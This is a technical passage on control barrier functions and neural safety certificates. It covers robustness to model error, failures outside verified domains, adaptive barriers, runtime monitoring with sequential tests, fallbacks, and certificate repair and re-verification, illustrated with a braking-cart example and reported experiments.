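At B = −εL/α the right side is zero, so B cannot fall further. A system that starts in the certified set may leave it, but it stays in the slightly larger set where B ≥ −εL/α. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) showed in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that a relaxed set of this kind stays invariant under disturbances. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) developed the property for disturbances that add to the action in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, and called it input-to-state safety.

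Suppose a cart whose filter was built for a flat track runs on a slope that adds 0.4 m/s² of acceleration, at speeds of up to 10 m/s. The error affects only the speed, and the gradient of h with respect to speed is at most 10/4 = 2.5. With α = 1 per second, h stays above −0.4 × 2.5 = −1 m. Engineers who expect this slope could place the wall 1 m closer in the specification. Doubling α would halve the shortfall but also let the cart approach faster before the filter intervenes.

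This result requires the barrier condition to hold throughout the larger set, so proofs that cover only states with B ≥ 0, like those of Vertovec and colleagues, are not enough. Action limits also restrict how large the set can be. With 5 m/s² of braking, the cart can meet the condition outside its certified set only while h ≥ −v/4. On the slope, h falls below this limit as the cart comes to rest, and the 1 m bound holds only because full braking there still makes h rise. With brakes capped at 3 m/s², the error reaches 2 m/s² and the formula would give −5 m. But at 10 m/s the condition can hold only down to −2.5 m, so the formula does not apply.

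The error also has to be bounded. Kolathaya and Ames give the example x' = −x + x²u, where the safe states are x ≤ 2. The action u = 0 is safe because x then moves towards zero, and h = 2 − x satisfies the barrier condition. But if a disturbance adds 1 to u, then x' = −x + x². At x = 2, x' is 2, and x grows without limit. The disturbance's effect is proportional to x², so no single ε bounds it. They instead use the action u = −x², which pushes back hardest where the disturbance has the most effect. It guarantees x ≤ 2.25 for a disturbance of size 1, as long as the actuators can deliver an action that grows with x².

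Designs differ in what they guarantee when the error is larger than expected. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* describes controllers that keep the original set invariant under small actuation errors and a larger set invariant under bigger ones. Another design in the paper gives only the first guarantee, so it puts no bound on the violation once the error passes its threshold. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) expresses many of these robust conditions in one form, whose parameters determine how cautious the controller is.

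### When safety fails abruptly

Outside the verified domain, a certificate may fail abruptly because neither training nor proof constrains the network's value there. The filter's behavior beyond the domain depends partly on the type of network. For example, the earlier table covers the cart's ReLU barrier B = d − R(v) − R(v − 4) − R(v − 8) up to 12 m/s, and at higher speeds its last linear piece continues. At 24 m/s, B is zero 60 m from the wall, but the cart needs 72 m to stop at the guaranteed 4 m/s². The filter would at least report a problem, because the condition at that state requires 8 m/s² of braking, twice what is guaranteed.

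A tanh network can fail without any such report. Far from the training data, its neurons typically saturate, so B becomes almost constant and its gradient almost zero. If that constant is positive, the condition reduces to α(B) ≥ 0, which every action satisfies, so the filter allows even full acceleration towards the wall.

States inside the intended domain can cause the same problem if the training data do not cover them. Some methods label a state safe if an action leads from it to a state with positive B. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) points out that if the data do not cover a state, they probably do not cover its successors either, so the label depends on a meaningless value of B. Its method accepts only successors that are safe and similar to the data. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*,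 train the barrier to keep the system away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones. In their experiments, this improved safety with little effect on task performance.

A new obstacle invalidates the specification even if the plant and the network work correctly. Suppose someone parks a second cart 10 m before the wall when the first cart is 20 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s. The filter computes h = 7.5 m and requires only 1 m/s² of braking. If the controller always brakes as little as the filter allows, the moving cart hits the parked one at about 7.7 m/s, even though h stays positive and changes exactly as proved until the collision.

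*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two failures when a new obstacle appears after deployment. The controller never learned to avoid the obstacle, and the certificate may classify states inside it as safe. Changing only the controller therefore does not restore the proof. The repair method relies on the machine's perception system to identify the obstacle.

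Engineers can avoid some of these failures by expressing the state relative to the nearest obstacle, so that one barrier works for many layouts. But according to *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026), relative coordinates may discard information needed to predict how they will change. For the cart, the distance to an obstacle and the cart's speed v are enough if the obstacle is stationary. If the obstacle rolls towards the cart at 2 m/s, the distance shrinks at v + 2 m/s, which can't be calculated from the distance and v alone. Bhave and Khound give conditions under which a verified barrier transfers to every obstacle in a family. In their tests, coordinates that didn't meet these conditions led to collisions or to a barrier condition that failed near hover. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, coordinates fixed to its body met the conditions exactly.

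### Violation rates under a changed plant

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, tested a learned filter on a simulated small-scale race car. The car drives among obstacles on a track 50 m long and 4 m wide, guided by a planner that simulates random action sequences. The filter uses neural networks for both the car's dynamics and the barrier. The researchers trained all the networks at a tyre friction coefficient of 1.0, then lowered the friction in the simulated car only. An episode counts as unsafe if the car hits something or leaves the track.

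| Tyre friction | Unsafe episodes, planner alone | Unsafe episodes, with the learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (as in training) | 12 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 0.85 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 0.70 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The filter still helped when friction was 30% lower, but 16 episodes are too few to establish the rate of unsafe episodes. Even if the true rate were 17%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 16. Vamsi and colleagues also did not formally verify the barrier. They chose the smallest margin they tested at which the network misclassified no unsafe states in a held-out sample.

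The filter treats the actuator limits as fixed but may relax the barrier condition at a penalty. The optimisation problem therefore always has a solution, so finding one is not evidence of safety. The frequency of relaxation is more informative. The filter relaxed the condition in 0.16% of steps at the original friction, 1.4% at 0.85 and 1.0% at 0.70. The share rose sharply when the friction changed, but it did not grow with the size of the change.

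In the same study, a filter with the wrong model led to far more unsafe episodes than no filter. The researchers tested a hand-written barrier for a kinematic model, which leaves out the simulated car's tyre slip and actuator lag. At 3.5 m/s, 58 of 200 episodes with this filter were unsafe, compared with 1 for the planner alone. At 4 m/s, the numbers were 70 and 12.

The learned filter also failed when the car went faster. At 6 m/s the front tyres reach the limit of their grip and the effect of steering on the wall barrier changes sign, so the filter corrects in the wrong direction and steers into the wall. A larger safety margin in B would not fix the sign error. Vamsi and colleagues suggest planning several steps ahead instead.

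A controller can fail just outside the parameter range its certificate covers. *Preview-Based Relative-Motion Control of an Insertion Tool for Neural-Thread Placement* (2026) describes a simulated controller that moves a 1 g tool in step with pulsating tissue. Its stability certificate, which is not learned, covers masses from 0.6 to 1.5 times the nominal value. At both ends of this range, the average position error in contact with the tissue was almost the same as at the nominal mass, about 1.1 to 1.2 micrometres. At 0.5 times the nominal mass, the controller's optimisation problem had no solution after 0.14 s.

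An irregular heartbeat, which breaks the assumption of regular motion, raised the error to 42.2 micrometres and nearly quadrupled the peak force on the tissue. Tests that varied only the model's parameters would not have revealed these increases.

Other simulations compare hand-written filters under model error. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), a quadrotor with a standard CBF filter collided with an obstacle. Two adaptive filters kept it safe but made its path oscillate more.

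Much less evidence comes from hardware. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptive filter on a small quadrotor with wind and a swinging payload that it suddenly released, and on a small race car with changing tyre friction. The barriers in that work are not learned. Vamsi and colleagues, whose filter is learned, list its transfer to hardware as an open problem.

### Certificates that cover a range of plants

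The simplest protection is to include the expected changes in the proof. *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2021) trains one function for several scenarios, such as different masses. At every state, a single action must satisfy the certificate's condition in all scenarios. If the parameter enters the dynamics linearly, the condition at a weighted average of scenarios is the weighted average of the individual conditions, so the guarantee extends to every parameter value between the scenarios. A mass m affects acceleration through 1/m, so engineers have to use 1/m as the parameter.

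This approach doesn't require measuring the parameter online, but the machine must always operate as if the worst case held. A cart certified for weak brakes, for example, has to keep the longer stopping distance even when its brakes are perfect. Robust methods for hand-written barriers have the same problem. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, acknowledge that the initial bounds may be highly conservative, and use data from operation to shrink the set of possible parameters.

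### Certificates with the parameter as an input

A certificate network can also take the changing parameter as an extra input. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, trained one for a vehicle that must avoid a pursuer. Both move at 0.75 m/s. The vehicle can normally turn at up to 5 rad/s, but only at up to 2.5 rad/s during a simulated engine failure.

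When the network takes the parameter as an input, its output immediately shows that the vehicle's state is now unsafe, so the vehicle evades until the engine recovers and narrowly escapes. A network fixed at normal conditions classifies the same state as safe, so the vehicle continues towards its goal, starts evading too late and collides.

The cart's h becomes d − v²/(2b), with the guaranteed braking b as an input. If b drops from 4 to 3 m/s² while the cart is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, h drops from 7.5 m to 3.3 m. The cart is still in the certified set, and the filter brakes harder from then on. If the same change happens at the same speed 12.5 m from the wall, h drops from 0 to −4.2 m. The updated certificate is correct, but no action can prevent the collision. The cart therefore stays safe through a sudden change only if its state lies in the certified sets for both the old and the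 new b. If the brakes can weaken without warning, the cart must always keep the distance required for the weaker brakes, so making b an input has no benefit.

The benefit comes with gradual changes, but the filter must then include the additional term b'v²/(2b²) in h'. For brakes that lose 0.1 m/s² of deceleration every second, with b = 4 m/s² and v = 12 m/s, this term lowers h' by 0.45 m/s. A filter that updates b but omits the term allows h to fall too fast.

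Borquez and colleagues assume that the machine can measure the parameter and that engineers foresaw which parameters would change. Training took 75 minutes on one graphics card, about as long as for a fixed parameter, but the network only approximates the true safety function and has no formal proof. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that such a network's guarantee cannot be stronger than its training target and model allow. A proof would have to cover the parameter as an additional dimension.

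*Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) uses networks that take the initial states, unsafe regions and time horizon as inputs. The system generates a certificate for the current situation and validates it online, instead of proving every case in advance. If it cannot establish safety, it switches to an alternative action.

### Adaptive barrier functions

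Adaptive methods do not need to measure the parameter. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) adjusts an estimate during operation and accounts for its error in the safety condition. Suppose the cart is on an unknown constant slope w between 0 and 1 m/s², and ŵ is the filter's estimate. Consider

H = h − (w − ŵ)²/(2γ),

where γ is a positive constant that sets the speed of adaptation. Differentiating gives

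H' = [−v − (v/4)(u + ŵ)] + (w − ŵ)(ŵ'/γ − v/4).

The filter can compute the first bracket but not w − ŵ. But if it updates the estimate at the rate ŵ' = γv/4, the second term is zero for any w. H then doesn't decrease as long as the filter keeps the first bracket nonnegative, so if H starts nonnegative, h stays nonnegative. Since w − ŵ can be as large as 1 at the start, the cart must start with h ≥ 1/(2γ), or 0.5 m for γ = 1.

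The estimate need not approach the true slope. At 10 m/s it rises by 2.5 m/s² every second, even on a flat track, until it reaches its upper limit of 1. This simple version is also very restrictive, because an approaching cart must brake at 4 m/s² or more to keep the first bracket nonnegative, however far away the wall is. Robust adaptive versions let H fall, but not below zero. They need a known range for the parameters, as in *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022).

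Weak brakes are a harder case than a slope because the unknown parameter multiplies the action. Wang and Xu (2023) handle this case in *Adaptive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* by using known bounds on the parameters. They check that a safe action exists regardless of the current estimate.

Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, construct one barrier for each possible model and use adaptation to select among them. Switching barriers can break the safety guarantee, so they also adjust the speed of adaptation online. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves that, when the uncertain parameters enter the dynamics linearly, its adaptive filter allows every action that the corresponding robust filter allows.

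A network can also choose the filter's parameters, such as α, during operation. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) warns that directly predicted values may be invalid at the current state, in which case there is no guarantee.

Sudden changes are hard for adaptive methods. If w jumps, so does the squared error in H, and H can become negative at once. AL-Sunni and colleagues point out a related problem with standard robust adaptive filters, which rule out parameter values as data accumulate and do not readmit them. If the brakes fail after the filter has ruled out weak brakes, the true value is no longer in the filter's remaining set of parameter values.

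One method uses a bank of candidate models. At every step it compares each model's recent predictions with the measured motion, keeps the models whose error is within a tolerance of the best, and enforces the barrier condition for all of them. It discards measurements after a fixed number of steps, so a rejected model can return to the set. In simulations with an unknown payload and sudden wind reversals, a quadrotor using this filter reached the goal safely from every random starting state. With the adaptive and robust filters used for comparison, it did so in 0% to 88% of runs.

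The guarantee holds only if the kept set includes a model that is at least as conservative about the barrier as the real plant, and the filter's problem has a solution. With zero tolerance, the filter uses only the best-fitting model, and with a large tolerance it becomes a robust filter for the whole bank. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a sufficient tolerance exists if the bank contains a suitable model, but the controller cannot calculate the smallest sufficient tolerance, so they choose the tolerance by experiment.

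For the cart, models with braking limits of 3, 4 and 5 m/s² predict the same motion when it brakes gently, so all three stay in the set of models that fit the recent measurements, and the filter has to allow for a limit of 3 m/s². A hard stop at 4 m/s² can rule out the 3 m/s² model, but only until that stop drops out of the recent measurements.

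## Detecting an invalid certificate and repairing it

Engineers can test some premises of a proof while the machine runs, using the states and actions that the filter already records. The simplest test compares the state with the limits of the verified domain, which takes four comparisons per step for the cart. The program should also test the predicted next state against these limits, because no proof covers the filter's actions once the cart passes 12 m/s. But a cart with overheated brakes can crash without leaving the domain, so engineers also need to test whether the plant's motion matches the model.

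### Predicted and observed changes in B

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, monitor a learned controller together with its certificate. Their monitor issues a warning if the state is unsafe, if B is negative, or if B falls faster than the barrier condition allows. It needs no model of the plant because it estimates the rate from two consecutive measurements:

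B' ≈ (B(next state) − B(current state)) / Δt.

The cart from the earlier example, whose brakes deliver at most 3 m/s², is moving at 10 m/s on a flat track, 12.5 m from the wall. Here h = 0 and the filter requests braking at 4 m/s². After 0.1 s, h is −0.246 m, so the estimated rate of change of h is −2.46 m/s. The condition requires a rate of at least zero, so the fault can be detected after a single step.

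Engineers who have a model can often detect a fault earlier by comparing the observed change in h with the predicted change. At a distance of 20 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the condition lets h fall at up to 7.5 m/s. Suppose the controller commands braking at 3 m/s² without intervention from the filter, but a heavy payload halves the response. The model predicts that h will change at −2.5 m/s, but it actually changes at −6.25 m/s. The actual rate still satisfies the condition, so the monitor of Yu and colleagues would give no warning. The 3.75 m/s difference from the prediction reveals the payload's effect while h is still 7.5 m.

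Both comparisons need a tolerance. The estimate of B' can be wrong by up to half of Δt times the largest second derivative of B along the motion, which for the cart is 0.56 m/s at Δt = 0.1 s. A shorter interval reduces this error but amplifies measurement noise. If each value of h can be off by 1 cm, the noise adds an error of up to 0.2 m/s at 0.1 s and 2 m/s at 0.01 s. The maximum total error is smallest at about 0.06 s, where it is 0.67 m/s. Yu and colleagues bound the estimation error in a similar way, but their bound contains constants of the dynamics, which they assume to be unknown, so the monitor's user has to estimate these constants.

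The tolerance must also cover every disturbance that the proof permits. If slopes may add 1 m/s² of acceleration, h' can deviate by v/4, or 2.5 m/s at 10 m/s. Brakes that fall 1 m/s² short of a request are then indistinguishable from a slope. This is harmless on a flat track, because the filter's slope margin covers any acceleration error of up to 1 m/s².

Monitoring the certificate has a further advantage for a Lyapunov function V, because a single measured rise in V beyond the tolerance contradicts the certificate, while no finite run can show that a system will never converge.

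Neither comparison reveals a parked cart missing from the specification, because h behaves as proved until the collision. The comparisons also cover only what the machine has done. If a cart has braked only gently all week, its data contain no evidence about hard braking. A scheduled brake test provides that evidence. Braking at 5 m/s² from 5 m/s takes one second and 2.5 m, and the operators can run the test far from the wall.

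Yu and colleagues also describe a predictive monitor that estimates the time left before a violation and warns if it is below a threshold. For example, a cart with h = 7.5 m that coasts at 10 m/s leaves its certified set in 0.75 s.

### A sequential test for noisy systems

In a noisy system, a single rise in B does not show that the certificate is invalid. Cao and colleagues monitor supermartingale certificates, whose value may rise in individual steps but not in expectation. The monitor therefore has to test during the run whether B rises more than chance would explain.

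The monitor starts each run with an evidence score M = 1. Before each step, it chooses a number λ ≥ 0 using only past data. After the step, it multiplies M by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B. It raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm, not the α in the barrier condition.

If the certificate is valid, the expected value of δ is zero or less, so the expected factor is at most 1 whatever λ is. M is then a supermartingale that starts at 1, and the same argument that bounds the probability of an accident shows that the probability of a false alarm is at most α. This bound covers the whole run, so the monitor can check M at every step without raising the false alarm rate. M stays nonnegative as long as λ is at most 1/B, since B cannot fall by more than its current value.

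With δ = 0.1, λ = 2 and α = 0.05, each rise multiplies M by 1.2 and the alarm threshold is 20. M is 18.5 after 16 rises and 22.2 after 17, so the alarm comes at the 17th rise. The rises cannot all be consecutive, because with λ = 2, B must be at most 0.5 before each step, and 17 rises of 0.1 add up to 1.7. B has to fall in between, and M keeps its gains only if λ is zero during the falls, since with λ = 2 a fall of 0.1 would multiply M by 0.8 and more than cancel a rise.

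The parked cart in the wind has the certificate B = 2^(−d), and gusts move it 1 m every second, towards the wall with probability 1/3 and away from it otherwise. If the wind turns, the probability of a gust towards the wall might become 2/3. With λ = 1/B, each gust towards the wall doubles M and each gust away halves it, so M passes 20 when the cart is 5 m closer to the wall than at the start. At the new probability this takes 15 s on average, and a cart that started 10 m from the wall is then still 5 m from it.

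If the cart started 4 m from the wall, M is only 16 when the cart touches it, and the monitor never raises an alarm. If B rises without interruption, a better choice of λ would not help, because M cannot grow faster than B. The valid certificate allowed this accident with probability 1/16 (6.25%), so one such accident is not evidence against the certificate at the 5% level.

The rule λ = 1/B makes M equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.4, M ends at only 2. Setting λ to zero during the fall and to 1/B during the climb would bring M to 20. Cao and colleagues approximate this second rule with an adaptive one. It divides a running sum of changes in B by a running sum of their squares, caps the result at 1/B and a fixed limit, and sets λ to zero if the sum of changes is negative. Older changes count for less, so an early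 fall does not hide a later rise.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Cao and colleagues tested both rules on systems with valid and invalid certificates. They simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with α = 5%. In one invalid case, a Van der Pol oscillator had a valid polynomial certificate, but they applied an extra push to the oscillator from step 100 onwards. In the other, a two-dimensional system had a neural barrier that was wrong from the start. For both, they computed a state at which the expected next value of B exceeds the current one.

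The table gives results for a constant threshold of 20. "Highest alarm rate" is the share of runs that raised an alarm, for the starting state where alarms were most frequent.

| System | Highest alarm rate, λ = 1/B | Highest alarm rate, adaptive | Starting states with over 5% alarms, λ = 1/B | Starting states with over 5% alarms, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional system, valid | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
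| Oscillator, valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator with push, invalid | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| Neural barrier, invalid | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

False alarms stayed below 5% everywhere, as the theorem requires. The adaptive rule detected the invalid certificates from far more starting states but still missed the fault in many runs. With a stricter threshold early in the run, it raised an alarm in 47% of all runs for each invalid certificate. For the neural barrier, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and runs of 100 steps gave no alarms.

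The 5% false-alarm limit applies to each run separately, so a machine that makes 100 runs a day could average five false alarms a day. To keep the probability of any false alarm below 5% over 1,000 runs, engineers can divide α by 1,000, which raises the threshold to 20,000. If each rise is by a factor of 1.2, an alarm then takes 55 rises instead of 17.

These experiments also show that an alarm is evidence against the certificate but a poor predictor of imminent harm. The oscillator with the push never left its safe set, whether or not runs were stopped at the alarm, yet the condition on B failed and triggered an alarm in 47% of its runs. For the neural barrier, 42.9% of runs left the safe set when the monitor could not intervene. Stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 22.7%, so more than a fifth of all runs became unsafe before any alarm. The absence of an alarm therefore does not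 prove the certificate valid.

### A robot arm with faulty commands

Cao and colleagues also monitored π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. In a simulator, it controlled an arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

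Each task had its own barrier network, with 134 inputs, trained on 20 runs without faults. These barriers were never proved valid, so an alarm could mean that the robot had changed or that the barrier had been wrong all along. Evaluating the barrier and updating the evidence took 0.43 ms per step on average, less than 1% of the 50 ms control step.

They then introduced six faults. Four rotated the arm's horizontal commands by 90° to 180°, and one of these also had a dead zone that ignored small commands. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 N. They ran each fault on three tasks from ten starting states, for a total of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm went off, the robot stopped and locked its joints.

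The researchers varied the threshold over the 300 steps of a run. A low early threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones, while a high early threshold suppresses alarms from brief fluctuations. All three versions of the threshold end at 1/α, with α = 10%.

| Threshold early in the run | Bound on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs with the stop | Median time from alarm to exit |
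|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 27% | 137 of 180 | 19 of 180 | 2.6 s |
| Constant | 10% | 131 of 180 | 40 of 180 | 3.2 s |
| Higher | 10% | 63 of 180 | 65 of 180 | 2.5 s |

Without the stop, 83 of the 180 faulty runs were unsafe. The median times cover only runs in which the alarm came before the arm would have left the workspace. None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm at any threshold, though 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

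The monitor mostly missed fast exits. With the 25 N push on the drawer task, and with commands rotated by 137° or 180° on the bowl task, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), often before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, because a faster alarm requires either larger changes in B or a higher risk of false alarms.

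Under the weaker push of 10 N, the arm never left the workspace, but 15 of 30 runs triggered an alarm at the low early threshold. Twelve of the 30 runs completed their task without the stop, and ten completed it with the stop.

### What has to follow an alarm

After an alarm, the machine needs a fallback whose own guarantee does not rest on the failed premise. Since the monitor seldom identifies that premise, engineers have to go through the candidates in advance. For the cart they include:

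| Failed premise | Fallback that fails with it | Fallback that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver 5 m/s² | Full braking with the same brakes | A separate emergency brake |
| Slopes add at most 1 m/s² | A backup controller proved for the same slopes | An emergency brake tested on steeper slopes |
| The wall is the only obstacle | A backup that brakes only for the wall | An immediate stop, if the next few metres are clear |
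| The state estimate is accurate | Any controller that uses the estimate | Friction brakes applied at full force |

Locking the robot arm's joints is a good fallback for rotated commands because it doesn't depend on their direction. A fallback that steered the arm back to the middle of its workspace would have driven it outwards under a 180° rotation. But some machines can't stop safely. A drone that switches off its motors falls, so it needs a separately tested landing controller.

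The fallback also has to work from every state in which an alarm can occur, after allowing for the detection delay. Suppose the cart has an emergency brake that delivers 3 m/s² whatever happens to the main brakes, and the monitor needs up to 0.5 s to detect a fault. At a constant 10 m/s, the cart travels 5 m before the alarm and 16.7 m while stopping, so it needs 21.7 m. The original certificate requires only 12.5 m. To cover this fault, engineers have to keep the cart farther away or slow it down. At 12.5 m, its speed limit drops from 10 to 7.3 m/s.

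Keeping this extra distance for every conceivable fault may be impractical. Engineers then have to state which faults the fallback covers and rely on maintenance or inspection for the rest. Yu and colleagues use their monitor's warnings to collect data for a repair. The monitor has no fallback of its own, and they contrast it with shielding, which switches to a backup policy known to be safe.

The alarm should also stay on until someone finds the cause. Brakes capped at 3 m/s² behave normally during gentle driving, so the evidence of a fault can shrink again even though the fault remains.

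### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

If the plant still matches its model and only an obstacle is new, most of the old proof remains useful. Lv and colleagues keep the old controller and certificate in most of the state space and replace them only near the obstacle. They work in discrete time with a fixed controller, and their certificate B is zero or less at certified states. At each step, the new value of B must be at most k times the current value, for some k between 0 and 1, so B remains zero or less if it starts there.

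The repair method first draws a box, called the repair region, around the obstacle. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on every side, so an obstacle from 2 to 3 m gives a repair region from 0 to 5 m. A small region leaves no room to steer around the obstacle, and a large one is harder to certify. At 60% of the default margin, the repair failed on all four benchmarks. For the pendulum, the repair took 14.5 s at the default margin and 160 s with a margin 20% larger, not counting the final verification. With a margin 40% larger than the default, the quicker repairs failed, and retraining inside the region took another 863 s.

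Inside the region, the method tries up to three repairs.

1. It keeps the controller and all layers of the certificate network except the last. The new certificate is B_new(x) = w·φ(T(x)), where T shifts and stretches the new region onto one with an existing certificate, φ is the output of the last hidden layer, and w holds the new weights. All the certificate's conditions are linear in w, so a linear program can find suitable weights or show that none exist within the chosen bounds.
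2. If no suitable weights exist, it also changes the local controller. The linear program computes the smallest total violation of the conditions, and gradient descent adjusts the controller to reduce it. The program then runs again.
3. If this takes too long, the method trains a new controller and certificate for the repair region only.

The linear program checks the conditions at grid points. To extend the result to the states in between, Lv and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to bound how much each condition can change between a state and its nearest grid point, and they require each condition to hold by at least that margin at every grid point. A finer grid allows smaller margins but adds constraints.

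The repaired certificate must also be compatible with the old one. The machine could be safe under B outside the region but have a positive B_new when it enters, or the new controller could send it back to a state where the old B is positive. Lv and colleagues compute which states can cross in each direction and bound both certificates there. They may multiply B_new by a positive number s to make the values match.

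Suppose k = 0.8 outside the region and 0.5 inside. Just before entry, the old B may be as low as −0.5, and just after entry, B_new is at most −0.2. The check requires −0.2s ≤ 0.8 × (−0.5), so s must be at least 2. Just before exit, B_new may be as low as −0.3, and just after exit, the old B is at most −0.4. The check requires −0.4 ≤ 0.5 × (−0.3)s, so s can be at most about 2.67. Any s in this range joins the two certificates. With less favourable numbers there may be no such s, in which case the repair region or the local controller has to change.

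### How well the local repair works

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles in turn to each of four benchmarks, including a pendulum and a car that must climb a hill, and all 20 repairs succeeded.

| Repair that succeeded | Number of repairs | Total time, including verification |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program alone | 15 | 11–86 s |
| Joint update of controller and certificate | 3 | 50–68 s |
| Local retraining | 2 | 322 s and 932 s |

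On three of the four benchmarks, repairing the certificate took longest for the first obstacle. On the fourth, the second obstacle took slightly longer than the first (54 s compared with 50 s). For the car and the pendulum, the original certificate was a poor starting point for every obstacle, but after one local retraining, the linear program could adapt the retrained certificate to the next four obstacles.

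Retraining the whole controller and certificate succeeded within two hours in only 3 of the 20 cases. In these three, local repair was 3.5, 22 and 26 times faster, for a reported average of 17.3. No full retraining run at two higher learning rates produced a verified result. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's before the obstacles appeared.

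They also compared the repair with a shield that checks and corrects actions during every run. Over 200 runs with one to three obstacles, the repairs always took less total computing time than the shield. For the first obstacle, the shield used between 0.5 and 7 s per run, so its total computing time exceeds that of the repair after about 50 to 133 runs, depending on the benchmark. A shield is therefore the better choice for an obstacle that will be present for only a few runs. The simulated success rate was 100% for the repaired systems and at least 97% for the shield.

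An 11 s repair is too slow to avoid an obstacle directly ahead, because a cart at 10 m/s travels 110 m in that time, so the machine needs to use its fallback first. The new guarantee applies to runs that start in the original set of initial states, so it doesn't automatically cover a machine that was already next to the obstacle when the obstacle appeared. Operators should therefore return the machine to a state in that set before they switch to the repaired controller.

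The method assumes that the dynamics are known and unchanged and that perception reports the obstacle's position correctly. Lv and colleagues do not address model errors or noisy state estimates, although they note that known error bounds could be used to enlarge the obstacle or the margins. Their proof for several obstacles requires that the machine cannot jump directly from one repair region into another, and overlapping obstacles must share a region. The method is hard to extend to machines with many state variables because it relies on a grid.

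### Repairing after a change in the dynamics

If the plant has changed, a new proof cannot rely on the old model. Yu and colleagues collect the states at which their monitor issues a warning, add them to the training data, and retrain the controller and certificate. They repeat this until the monitor finds no more violations. This raised the share of safe runs in their experiments on two control tasks. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee correctness at every state without further assumptions about the dynamics, so the loop can end while undetected violations remain.

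Cao and colleagues repaired the robot's behaviour without retraining the vision-language-action model. They used three additional runs to fit a linear relation between the commands and the arm's actual movement, then corrected later commands with the inverse of that relation. Of 180 faulty runs, the number that completed their task rose from 12 to 101, and the number that left the workspace fell from 83 to 1. The linear correction works well for rotated commands because the inverse of a rotation is another rotation.

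Cao and colleagues retrained the invalid neural barrier together with the controller. Unsafe runs fell from 42.9% to 0.04%, and the monitor no longer raised any alarms. But about 400 of the million runs still left the safe set, all without an alarm, and they say that the retrained barrier is not necessarily valid.

To regain a proof, engineers have to measure the changed plant, write a new model with new error bounds, and rerun the offline verification. The data from the alarm help with the measurement and provide counterexamples for training, but they do not replace the verification.

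### Verifying a changed network again

A retrained network needs a new proof even if its weights have barely changed, but the verifier can reuse work from the old one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the record of how branch and bound split the problem for the old network. The verifier starts from the final subproblems in that record, computes bounds for the new network on each, and splits further only where the bounds are too loose. The new proof is sound because the verifier recomputes every bound it relies on.

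In a small example from Ugare and colleagues, the original proof required bounds for 9 parts, of which 5 were final. Reusing the splits reduces the work to these 5, and removing splits that helped little the first time reduces it to 3. Their method was on average 3.8 times faster than starting again on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and 2.4 times faster on image classifiers. They prove that the old splits fit exactly if the weights change by less than a certain bound. After larger changes, the splits are usually still similar.

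These modest gains are plausible for certificates too. When every split makes two parts, about half of the parts are final. The Cart-Pole proof of Vertovec and colleagues took 36 minutes for 3 million regions, so checking only the final regions would take roughly 18 minutes, provided they all still pass. Checking only the final regions would not cut a proof from days to seconds.

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes ways to reduce re-verification further when the change to the network is limited. Engineers can verify a network whose weights are intervals instead of single numbers. Any later update that stays inside the intervals needs no new proof. The intervals must be narrow enough for the original verification to succeed, so this method suits small corrections better than retraining. If only the last layer changes, as in the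 linear program of Lv and colleagues, the verifier can reuse its results for all earlier layers.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method that stores combinations of split decisions the verifier has proved impossible and uses them to skip branches in related checks. A combination that is impossible in a region is also impossible in any part of it, as long as the network stays the same. This could help engineers who check one certificate on several smaller domains.

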